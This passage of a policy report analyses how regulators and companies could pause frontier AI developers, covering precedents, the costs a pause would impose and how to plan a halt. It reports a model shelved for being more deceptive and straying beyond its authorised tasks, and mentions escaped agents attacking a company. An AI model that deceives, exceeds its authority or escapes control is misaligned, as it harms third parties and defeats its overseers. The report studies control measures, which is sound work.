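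TikTok shut itself down in the US on the night of January 18, 2025, and told users that it hoped President-elect Trump would rescue it. Trump promised to delay the ban, and the app returned the next day after about 14 hours. The law allowed one 90-day extension, and only if the President certified that a sale was well advanced. Trump instead ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and issued four more such orders that year. The Attorney General assured Apple, Google and other companies in letters that they would not be liable.

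The people a TikTok ban would have hurt were unusually numerous and easy for politicians to hear. They included creators and small businesses that earned their living on the app. In 2024 TikTok prompted many of its users to call Congress, and the calls overwhelmed some offices. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in his first term, had come to credit it with helping him among young voters.

In January 2026 ByteDance handed most of its American business to a joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Critics doubted that the deal ended Chinese influence as completely as the law required, because ByteDance still licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company.

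ByteDance agreed to a deal after saying for years that it would not sell, so the threat of a ban achieved something even though nobody carried it out, much as threats that were unlikely to be carried out made lenders to large banks more careful. But TikTok kept operating for a year under the ownership that Congress had called a danger to national security. An AI regulator that needed to get a dangerous model off the market would gain little from a deal 12 months later.

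### The deepwater drilling moratorium

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. At the end of May the Interior Department stopped drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. The order interrupted work on 33 wells but did not affect wells already producing oil, so the Gulf's output continued much as before. An AI regulator could do something similar by stopping training while letting customers keep using existing models.

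Companies that served the rigs, led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, sued. On June 22 a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium as arbitrary. He thought the department had not explained why one rig's failure made all the others dangerous. He also noticed that the department's safety report seemed to claim that outside engineers supported the moratorium. In fact they had reviewed other recommendations, and several had publicly objected.

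On July 12 Salazar issued a second moratorium with a fuller explanation. It was defined by type of equipment instead of water depth, and was to last until November 30 at the latest. Politicians from oil states kept up the pressure, and Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, a Democrat, delayed the confirmation of President Obama's budget director over the moratorium. Salazar lifted it on October 12, after issuing new rules on well design and safety management. But operators still had to show that they could contain a blowout, and the department didn't approve a well of the kind it had halted until February 2011, so in practice the pause lasted about nine months.

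Job losses were smaller than officials had feared. The department had estimated in July that the moratorium could eliminate about 23,000 jobs. A government report in September put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000, partly because rig operators kept most of their crews and gave them maintenance work. BP, which had leased the rig, also set aside $100 million for rig workers who lost their jobs.

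Salazar had advantages that an AI regulator might not. Oil was visibly pouring into the sea until mid-July, so few people doubted the danger. The oil in a field also stays in the ground during a halt, whereas an AI developer's competitors can overtake it in a few months. The judge's objections could easily come up again, though, because a regulator that stopped every developer after one company's accident would need to explain why the others were dangerous too.

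### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company. Investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Nobody seriously disputed the OpenAI board's right to dismiss Sam Altman. But employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that money at risk. Microsoft, which had almost no warning, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, though he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Late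 on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The board was not trying to pause AI development, and ChatGPT stayed online throughout, so the case provides little evidence about whether customers would tolerate a pause. It does show that a company's staff can defeat a board that has full legal control.

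Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could have continued much the same work there with the computers they needed. A board that pauses a project risks losing staff this way whenever a competitor is hiring. A government is less exposed, since it can apply the same order to the new employer. The directors had also prepared badly. They offered staff no detailed reasons, and their first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, soon joined the campaign to bring Altman back.

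### Companies' promises to pause

Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety policies that describe when they would stop. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was the strictest well-known example. It committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did.

Most companies promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured a model's danger relative to what competitors had already released, so one company's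 carelessness could lower the standard for the rest.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anybody for Anthropic to stop training while competitors continued. The new policy still envisages a delay if Anthropic believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company had never announced a pause under the old policy, so nobody saw whether it would keep the commitment.

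Kaplan reasonably argues that the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and the promise was meant to reassure people that the company would stop even when stopping was expensive. By 2026 stopping would have cost far more. Time inconsistency would look like this from inside a company, but so would a sincere change of mind.

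Anthropic has since argued that AI companies should slow down together. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators at the companies and agreeing on checks as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus to mean that it will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission. The trust could therefore have the same trouble as OpenAI's old board.

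The law does little to make such promises binding. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety policy, according to Stelling and colleagues, who note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Such fines also give companies a reason to write vaguer policies.

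Yet developers sometimes stop without a binding promise. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training in the summer of 2026. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

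This was a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but it was also about the easiest kind of halt to carry out. Customers kept their existing models, and OpenAI could expect to sell them a better-behaved version within weeks. Releasing a model that deceived its users might have hurt the company more than delaying it.

### Which halts held

In this section, a halt "held" if it stayed in force until the company or the authority had dealt with the stated reason for it. By that standard, only the Fable order, the drilling moratorium and the shelving of Astra held. Anthropic's commitment never became a halt.

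| Case | Who had the power | Who was hurt | How they pushed back | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government, on an unstated legal basis | Anthropic, users, cyber defenders | Public argument and private talks | 19 days | A new classifier and promises to the government |
| ZTE, 2018 | Commerce Department, until the President intervened | ZTE, its staff and US suppliers | Through the Chinese government | 3 months | A fine and new management |
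| TikTok, 2025 | Congress, but the President controlled enforcement | Creators, users, ByteDance | Lawsuits, lobbying, appeals to users | About 14 hours | Orders not to enforce the law, then a partial sale |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Interior Department | Rig workers and service companies | A lawsuit and pressure in the Senate | 4½ months, or 9 in practice | New safety rules |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The nonprofit's directors | Staff and Microsoft | A threat to leave together | 5 days | The board gave way |
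| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023–2026 | Anthropic | Nobody | Not applicable | Never used | Anthropic withdrew it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's management | Mainly OpenAI | None known | Until a successor appeared in November | A new model |

The three halts that held were fairly narrow. Each stopped one or two models or one kind of drilling, and the companies still had other things to sell. The ZTE ban stopped nearly everything the company did, and the TikTok law would have closed the whole American service. OpenAI's board dismissed only one person, but most of the staff treated the dismissal as a threat to the whole company.

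Substitutes mattered in a similar way. Fable's users could switch to Opus 4.8, and the Gulf's existing wells kept producing, but ZTE could not quickly replace American chips. TikTok is an awkward case because its viewers could have moved to Instagram or YouTube within minutes, but its creators, who were the ones who complained, could not have moved their audiences so easily.

Halts also seem to work better when the company knows what it must do to resume, though the evidence for this is weaker. Oil companies could read the rules they had to meet, and OpenAI knew which tests Astra had failed. Anthropic, by contrast, began with a letter that did not explain the danger, and had to work out the conditions for resuming in negotiations. The law clearly told ByteDance to sell TikTok, but the ban still failed.

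Seven hand-picked cases cannot show that any of these features makes a halt last. Six of them were actual halts, of which three held. If an irrelevant feature turned up in three of the six at random, it would match the three successes exactly one time in 20. But anyone comparing cases can think of many features. With ten of them, all irrelevant and independent of one another, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is

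1 − (19/20)¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The judgments of success and failure are also disputable. A reader who counts the drilling moratorium as a failure, because a court blocked the first version, is left with two successes, both involving AI models that hardly anybody had used yet. Those halts may have lasted simply because they caused so little loss. The list also omits halts that officials considered and quietly dropped.

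None of these halts removed an AI model that hospitals or power companies had built into their daily work. The ZTE ban comes closest, because telephone networks in many countries ran on ZTE's equipment and needed its engineers and software updates. On July 2, eleven weeks after the ban began, the Commerce Department gave ZTE temporary permission to maintain existing networks and phones.

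## Work out what a pause would cost and who would pay

A regulator that might have to take away a model hospitals or power companies use every day should find out in advance who would be hurt, how badly and how soon. Otherwise, when it has to decide, the only detailed estimate available will be the developer's.

### How to take the inventory

1. Decide which activity would stop: training, internal use, a new release or existing service. Each needs a separate estimate.
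2. List everyone who depends on that activity, including people who depend on it through another company.
3. Estimate each one's loss from a pause of a day, a week, a month and six months.
4. Find out what they could use instead, how long switching would take, and whether the substitute could cope if everyone moved to it at once.
5. Sort each cost as unavoidable, avoidable by preparation, or created to deter a pause.

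Losses rarely grow in proportion to the length of the pause. Suppose a customer loses ℓ dollars a day without the service, can manage by hand for b days, and needs s days to move to another supplier. If the pause lasts T days, the customer loses about

ℓ × (min(T, s) − b),

or nothing if this is negative. Here min(T, s) is the shorter of the pause and the switching time. A hospital group that loses $1 million a day, can cope for two days and needs 30 days to switch would lose $17 million in a 19-day pause, which is how long Fable was offline. With a tested backup that took three days to start, it would lose $1 million. So $16 million of the loss is avoidable by preparation, less the cost of keeping the backup ready.

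Costs that a developer creates to deter a pause are harder to identify, because a regulator can't see motives. It can look at contract terms and ask whether they would make sense if nobody could order a pause. A contract that forbids a hospital from keeping a second supplier might fail this test. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as a large discount given in exchange for exclusivity, but if it doesn't, the regulator can prohibit the term without proving intent.

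An estimate of what a pause would cost can easily count the same loss twice. If a paused developer withholds $1 billion from a cloud company, the cloud company is $1 billion worse off, but the developer keeps the money. Society loses only to the extent that the computers sit idle. A fall in the developer's share price mostly reflects the revenue investors expect it to lose, which may already have been counted. The regulator therefore needs to know society's total loss to judge whether a pause is worthwhile, and each group's loss to predict who will oppose it.

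### Business customers

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). By the third quarter the company was earning roughly $183 million a day, so a complete 19-day halt would have put about $3.5 billion of revenue at risk.

Anthropic's own loss from a pause is a poor guide to its customers' losses. A programmer who can switch to a competitor's model in an afternoon loses very little. But a company might spend a few hundred dollars a month on a model that checks every order before it leaves the warehouse, and lose far more than that in a day without it.

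Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn adds that Anthropic is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, offering lower prices in return for minimum spending. Such contracts are ordinary business, but a customer that must pay for Claude anyway has less reason to pay for a backup too. The inventory should record whether each large customer could stop paying during a pause.

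Competitors would also need enough computing power to serve the paused developer's customers. Much of it could come from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own many of the machines the developer rents and could run other models on them. Someone would have to check beforehand how long the switch would take.

### Critical services and the armed forces

Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and investment management. Research from the European Central Bank (ECB) found that relying on the same few AI providers could expose these firms to shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). One pause could therefore disrupt both lending at one bank and fraud checks at another.

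Some of these institutions may not know that they depend on the developer. A hospital may buy its appointment system from a software company that sends requests to the developer's model. The regulator would have to ask the software company, and perhaps that company's suppliers, whether they use the model. The developer could help by listing its largest resellers, though it may not know how their customers use the model.

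A defence ministry would probably want to keep its part of the inventory secret. It might also exaggerate its dependence to keep a model it likes, so the regulator should ask which operations would stop and what the ministry would use instead. The US government's conduct in 2026 suggests its dependence varied a lot between uses. In February the President told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, but in June the government let some agencies and companies use Mythos again several days before the public got Fable back.

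### Suppliers

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of spending commitments before its share offering, and raised the figure to $900.9 billion in an amended filing on November 10. Most of it is for computing power and the infrastructure behind it. A temporary pause would affect only a small part of the total, though developers cite such numbers to show how much depends on them.

Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects $451.6 billion to fall due before the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $18 billion would fall due during a three-month pause.

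Anthropic would still have to make many of those payments. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum-spending agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can end these three agreements if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, but a government order against Anthropic would not be a breach by the supplier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total was conditional or came with termination rights.

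The suppliers' position therefore depends mainly on whether Anthropic can keep paying. Its commitments for the coming year average $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter. Halting service would cut off the revenue that helps cover them, while halting training would leave most of it in place, at least until customers preferred a rival's newer model. How long its cash would last needs a separate calculation, but Dario Amodei has said Anthropic plans its purchases around an unusually low growth forecast so that it could still pay if demand were lower than expected.

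But a training pause would leave a lot of equipment idle. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it could find no other use for the research computers, it would waste about $1.6 billion a month. It could use some of them to serve customers, or the cloud companies could rent them to someone else.

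OpenAI's figures are larger and less certain. In February 2026, it gave investors a computing target of about $600 billion by 2030, but a July presentation put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Some of the increase may come from counting different things. Partners finance much of the construction, so they could lose money that doesn't appear in OpenAI's accounts.

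OpenAI's commitments are also concentrated among a few suppliers. AIStockWire lists about $300 billion of AI computing contracts for Oracle, all of it from OpenAI. Microsoft has a similar total, with $250 billion from OpenAI. These figures count some contracts at their maximum value, so the actual amounts might be smaller, and most of OpenAI's cancellation terms aren't public. A regulator would need to see those terms, because a supplier that can't cancel for three months has a very different stake in a pause from one that can leave at once.

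### Lenders

The Federal Reserve found in November 2026 that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies that finance and build AI infrastructure. Most of this cannot be lending to AI developers, because it covers large technology companies, data-centre builders, electricity companies, private lending funds and special-purpose companies set up to own equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). If the government paused OpenAI for a month, a bank that had lent to Microsoft would almost certainly get its money back, but a fund that had lent to a new data centre with one tenant might not.

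Borrowing for AI computing passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Seven large technology companies have more than $3 trillion in guarantees, contract commitments and leases that have not started, none of which counts as debt on their balance sheets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that these obligations have grown faster than the companies' debt.

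The Bank of England estimates that the "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, might have to pay slightly more than $4 trillion in total. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) lists existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as the obligations covered. A pause would not make the companies pay all of it. The figure can't be added to the Federal Reserve's figures because the two central banks are largely counting the same companies.

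Direct losses from a pause may fall more heavily on lenders other than banks. The Federal Reserve considers US banks sound, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that a fall in AI assets would not do material direct damage to euro-area banks, but both point to risks at other lenders. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lending funds hold some of the riskier debt, and banks have close links with them.

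These links are difficult to trace. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a developer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of its shares as mainly strategic business partners. A supplier that is also a shareholder could lose both a customer and part of the value of its investment, so whoever compiles the inventory should add up each company's exposures before judging how badly a pause would hurt it.

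### Shareholders, pension funds and staff

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, according to the Associated Press. If a pause cut the share price by 10%, investors would lose $175 billion on paper. Some of that loss would fall on pension funds, whose members did not choose to invest in AI.

A recent market fall suggests that the financial system could survive a large loss on one developer, though it is weaker evidence about a shock to the whole industry. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week in November, over twice what Anthropic had been worth on its first day. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that prices partly rebounded and that the Bank of England saw only limited effects on other markets. The Bank also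 warned that a more severe fall could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds.

Even a short training pause could cost investors a lot if it delayed growth. OpenAI expects revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate and a pause delayed that growth by three months, 2030 revenue would be about $46 billion lower. This is close to a worst case, because a company that stops training can keep selling its existing models and may catch up later.

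Staff would still have work to do during a short pause, and the developer may well keep paying them. But many own shares, which could lose value, and some would rather join a competitor than wait. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues against bailouts, describing technology companies as groups of talented people who usefully move elsewhere when a company fails. Such moves would be less welcome during a pause, because staff could resume the same dangerous work at a competitor.

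For these groups, the sorting might come out roughly like this:

| Who depends on the developer | Unavoidable | Avoidable by preparation | Possibly created to deter a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | A few days of disruption | Weeks without a substitute | A ban on using a second supplier |
| Critical services | Weaker results from a backup model | Breakdowns because nobody knew the service used the model | Cheap contracts on condition that the customer scraps its old system |
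| Armed forces | Loss of the newest capabilities | Operations that rely on one supplier | Systems that only the developer's staff can run, for no technical reason |
| Suppliers and lenders | Later orders and payments | Data centres with no plan for another tenant | Debts that fall due across several companies after a pause order |
| Shareholders and pension funds | Lower expected profits | Panic about how long the pause will last | Guarantees that pass losses to the public |
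| Staff | Delayed projects | Resignations over uncertain pay | Share awards that expire if the government orders a pause |

The right-hand column gives examples to look for, and nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has adopted such terms.

### The dispute over a federal "backstop"

If a government guarantees a developer's debts, a pause would hurt the government too. People debated such guarantees in November 2025, but they were thinking of a financial failure rather than a pause.

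On November 5, Sarah Friar told a Wall Street Journal event that she expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" for OpenAI's investment in data centres. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly". In a podcast released the same day, Sam Altman predicted that the government would become "the insurer of last resort" because AI's effect on the economy would be so large.

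Both soon backed away, as Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* recounts. Friar wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that government and industry both needed to build American industrial capacity. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres. He said it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States, and that those guarantees would be open to other companies too.

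On November 6, Sacks ruled out any federal bailout for AI. The next day, officials told Bloomberg anonymously that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Altman's distinction between data centres and chip factories also matters for a pause. If the government guaranteed the debt on OpenAI's own data centres, a pause that made OpenAI default would cost taxpayers money, which would give officials another reason not to order one. A guarantee for a chip factory that sold to many developers would create much less of a conflict, because the factory could still sell chips to the other developers while OpenAI was paused.

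### Is any AI developer too big to fail?

Sacks argued that the US had at least five major developers of frontier models and that "If one fails, others will take its place." Albergotti agreed, and thought OpenAI would disappear like other once-great start-ups if it couldn't cover its costs. This is mostly convincing as far as customers are concerned. A business that uses a chatbot to draft letters has several alternatives, and even a programmer with a strong preference can manage with the second-best model for a month.

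It is less convincing for suppliers and lenders. Leicht doubts that the government would rescue OpenAI, but also doubts that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure, because its deals would collapse and investors would lose confidence. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the computing contracts that AIStockWire counted, so other developers might not want Oracle's data centres at anything near the price OpenAI agreed to pay. Leicht adds that politicians fear a stock market crash, and a president who takes credit for a rising market would be especially reluctant to cause one.

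However, much of the money is for data centres that nobody has built yet, and the existing ones would still be there after investors took their losses.

A government might also rescue a developer for strategic reasons, as the US government did in 1971 when it rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed because of its military importance. The technology journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, argued that a backstop "is not as insane as it sounds" if winning an AI race with China is a matter of survival. Someone who believes this may not be reassured that four American developers would remain if the one in trouble is the best.

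A large developer could still be paused for a few weeks, because a temporary order doesn't cancel OpenAI's contracts or stop it from being Oracle's customer in the future. The financial danger would grow if the pause went on too long, if nobody knew what would end it, or if investors concluded that every other developer would be paused next. A restructuring that broke up the largest contracts would need much more preparation than a short pause.

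### When replacing the developer makes a pause less useful

Competitors who can serve a paused developer's customers make the pause cheaper, but they may also build the same dangerous thing.

Suppose a pause would prevent expected harm of 100 and cause harm of 120, so it isn't worth ordering. Rivals then become able to take over most of the customers, and the harm caused by a pause falls to 40. If there is a 70% chance that a rival would cause the harm the pause was meant to prevent, the pause prevents only 30 and still isn't worth ordering. If that chance is 10%, the pause prevents 90 and is clearly worth ordering.

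The regulator has to ask whether the danger is limited to this developer. It may be if the cause is a fault in one model's safeguards or careless supervision of its agents. A new method for training models to attack computers is more likely to spread, or other developers may be a few months from finding it themselves. In that case the regulator may have to pause several developers, and the inventory must cover them together.

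The best substitute would be good enough for the customer's work but too weak to pose the danger. Many of Fable's users could fall back on the older Opus 4.8 rather than a rival's new frontier model. If a hospital can read scans or write letters with last year's model, a regulator can keep the hospital running without speeding up the race.

### Losing ground to a rival

A developer that stops training falls behind those that continue, and the one that stops may be the most careful. The stronger competitor that gains from a pause may therefore itself be the problem, whereas officials are glad when a stronger bank takes a failed bank's customers.

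The leaders of the main American developers made this argument in September 2026, when they backed Amodei's call to slow down together. Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details still needed work. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company can slow only its own work, so one that stopped alone could lose years of work and leave the world no safer.

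A short pause seems unlikely to set a developer back by years. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for weeks in the summer of 2026 and remained among the leaders. But they stopped only part of their work, and a developer whose staff left during a complete halt could fall behind by much longer than the halt lasted.

Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that on September 14 Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. A company doesn't need permission to slow down alone. But Sacks's own argument that rivals would replace a failed company also explains why each company hesitates to do so, and competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. A government order could stop them all at once and remove the fear of stopping alone.

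But an order from Washington would not stop developers in China. Amodei acknowledged in September that democracies feel they must keep a lead over China, which limits how far they can slow down. He thought the more ambitious forms of global agreement were unlikely.

### How much of the lead would a pause use up?

Suppose the best American developer is L months ahead of its best Chinese competitor and pauses for T months. Some of the competitor's progress comes from copying the leader, through published research, for instance, or by training on its models' answers. Call that share c. If no other American developer matters, the lead after the pause is

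L − (1 − c) × T.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. A three-month pause would cut a seven-month lead to four months if Chinese developers learned nothing from the leader, or to five and a half if half their progress came from copying.

But if a second American company is only one month behind the leader, pausing the leader alone shortens the country's lead over China by at most one month, however long the pause lasts. Pausing every American developer could eliminate the entire three-month lead. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against pausing one company and a much stronger one against pausing the industry. Competition among American developers is a stronger argument against pausing one company than against pausing them all, because a pause may achieve little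 if the others continue.

Followers have caught up quickly, which is one reason to take competition from China seriously. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on mathematics and programming tests. If the lead is that short, a six-month halt across the US industry could end it. The US would then have lost its influence over how the technology develops and any military advantage that came with the lead, and China's developers might be no more careful. The lead could be longer than the seven-month average, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them, but a government would be rash to count on that.

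Those who would still pause can reply that catching up is easier than overtaking. A follower knows that a method works and can study the result, but once it reaches the front it must run its own experiments, including the ones that fail. That takes computing power. China has had much less of it than the US, and a pause doesn't transfer any chips. In March 2025 the US had about 75% of the capacity in the large AI clusters that Epoch AI had catalogued, and China had 15%. The catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, so the exact shares are doubtful, but the gap is too wide to be an accident of which clusters it included.

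They can also point out that a lead is worth having only if the leader controls what it builds. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked a company that OpenAI had no quarrel with, and being ahead of China did not prevent it. Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anyone who accepts a figure near that should be willing to give up a few months' lead to reduce the risk modestly. But a pause might not reduce it if Chinese developers then ran the same risk themselves.

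An agreement with China would avoid the choice, and rivals have reached a similar one before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. But checking what a data centre is doing is harder than counting missiles, and a regulator facing a dangerous model this month can't wait for a treaty.

Pausing one developer for up to about a month seems likely to give up little of the US lead over China. The US government evidently thought it could accept such a loss in June 2026, when it took Anthropic's best models offline and delayed OpenAI's, although neither order stopped training. But a six-month halt to training across the industry could use up nearly all of a seven-month lead. The inventory should therefore include an estimate of the developer's lead over its nearest rivals at home and in China, and the regulator should update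 that estimate every few months.

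## Plan a halt that keeps essential services running

Bank resolution keeps a failed bank's critical functions going, for example by selling them to another bank or moving them into a bridge company. Similarly, a pause plan has to keep the services that depend on an AI developer running while the dangerous work stops.

### The few existing proposals

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of six bank regulation tools. For the living will, Mehta suggests "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans", which would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. This is the most direct proposal, but it takes up only a few lines of a table.

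Perez would require an interruption plan before a system goes into use, and the plan would bind everyone whose help is needed to stop it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for particular emergencies. The registry's staff could notice, for example, that three hospital groups all relied on the same backup supplier.

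Other work covers emergencies more generally. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a process for dealing with dangerous models already in use, from preparation to recovery. In September 2025, China issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with four levels of severity and four stages of response. But Chinese rules still mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

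Developers have published even less. Perez found nothing in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind about halting a model that is already running. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are privately preparing for a public revolt the day after a major incident, but handling a revolt is a different problem from keeping a hospital's software working.

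None of these proposals explains in detail how customers would manage during a pause. Bank and energy regulators have much more experience with this problem.

### Name the essential services

A plan should list essential functions rather than essential customers. A hospital might use one model both to sort emergency patients and to write its newsletter, and only the sorting needs to continue during a halt. A list of customers would be quicker to draw up, but it would also keep a lot of unimportant work running and give developers another reason to sign up hospitals.

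British financial regulators already require similar planning from banks and insurers, which must identify their important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption they could tolerate. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, wants firms to apply this method to the AI they use, but to account for declining accuracy as well. Firms usually measure disruption by how long a service is down, but a model that scores loan applications can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. Moving customers to a weaker model creates the same risk, so the plan needs a minimum accuracy for each service as well as a maximum outage.

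Essential services can run below their normal level during a halt. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum, such as enough capacity to triage patients or authorise payments, with separate rules for each sector. Existing American continuity rules for health data, electricity and banking do not require anyone to be able to deliver a service without AI. It makes sense to give much of this duty to the developer's customers, because a hospital knows better than a developer what its staff can do by hand.

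### Choose the narrowest halt that removes the danger

A regulator could disable one capability, withdraw one model, stop one kind of activity or stop the whole company. A narrow halt does less damage, so officials are more likely to order it, but it may not remove the danger. Suppose the danger would cause harm of 100 if it continued, a narrow halt would cost 10, and a broad halt that was certain to work would cost 40. If q is the chance that the narrow halt fails, it is the better choice when

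q × 100 < 40 − 10,

or when q is below 30%. Officials who could spot a failure within hours and widen the halt could accept a higher chance of failure, because less of the harm would happen first.

Even a narrow halt may need several companies to act. Perez lists six places to interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. If the developer stops the model from answering, the agent's program may keep running on a customer's server and carry out instructions it has already received. Cutting the power won't undo payments the agent has already made or emails it has already sent.

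The plan should therefore name a responsible person at each place and say who acts first. Perez points out that the Kill Switch Act doesn't specify a sequence. Some actions, such as large transfers and deletions, could also have a built-in delay so somebody can cancel them.

It may be better to halt specific activities than all work on a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that AI law should cover large developers instead of particular models, because the risks also come from the software and computing power around a model and from how the company behaves. The paper is about whom to regulate, but its argument applies to pauses too. In August 2026 OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It moved the model into isolated test environments, and development continued. A conditional halt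 like this costs much less than a complete one, but somebody outside the company must be able to check that the company is meeting the conditions.

Developers also need a technical way to stop only part of a service. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from everyone in June because it couldn't block only foreign users. A plan could require developers to show that they can switch off a model by country, type of customer or use. The model must have no control over the switch, and the switch must accept commands only from authorized people, since a forged order could cut off a hospital.

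### Return customers to an earlier model

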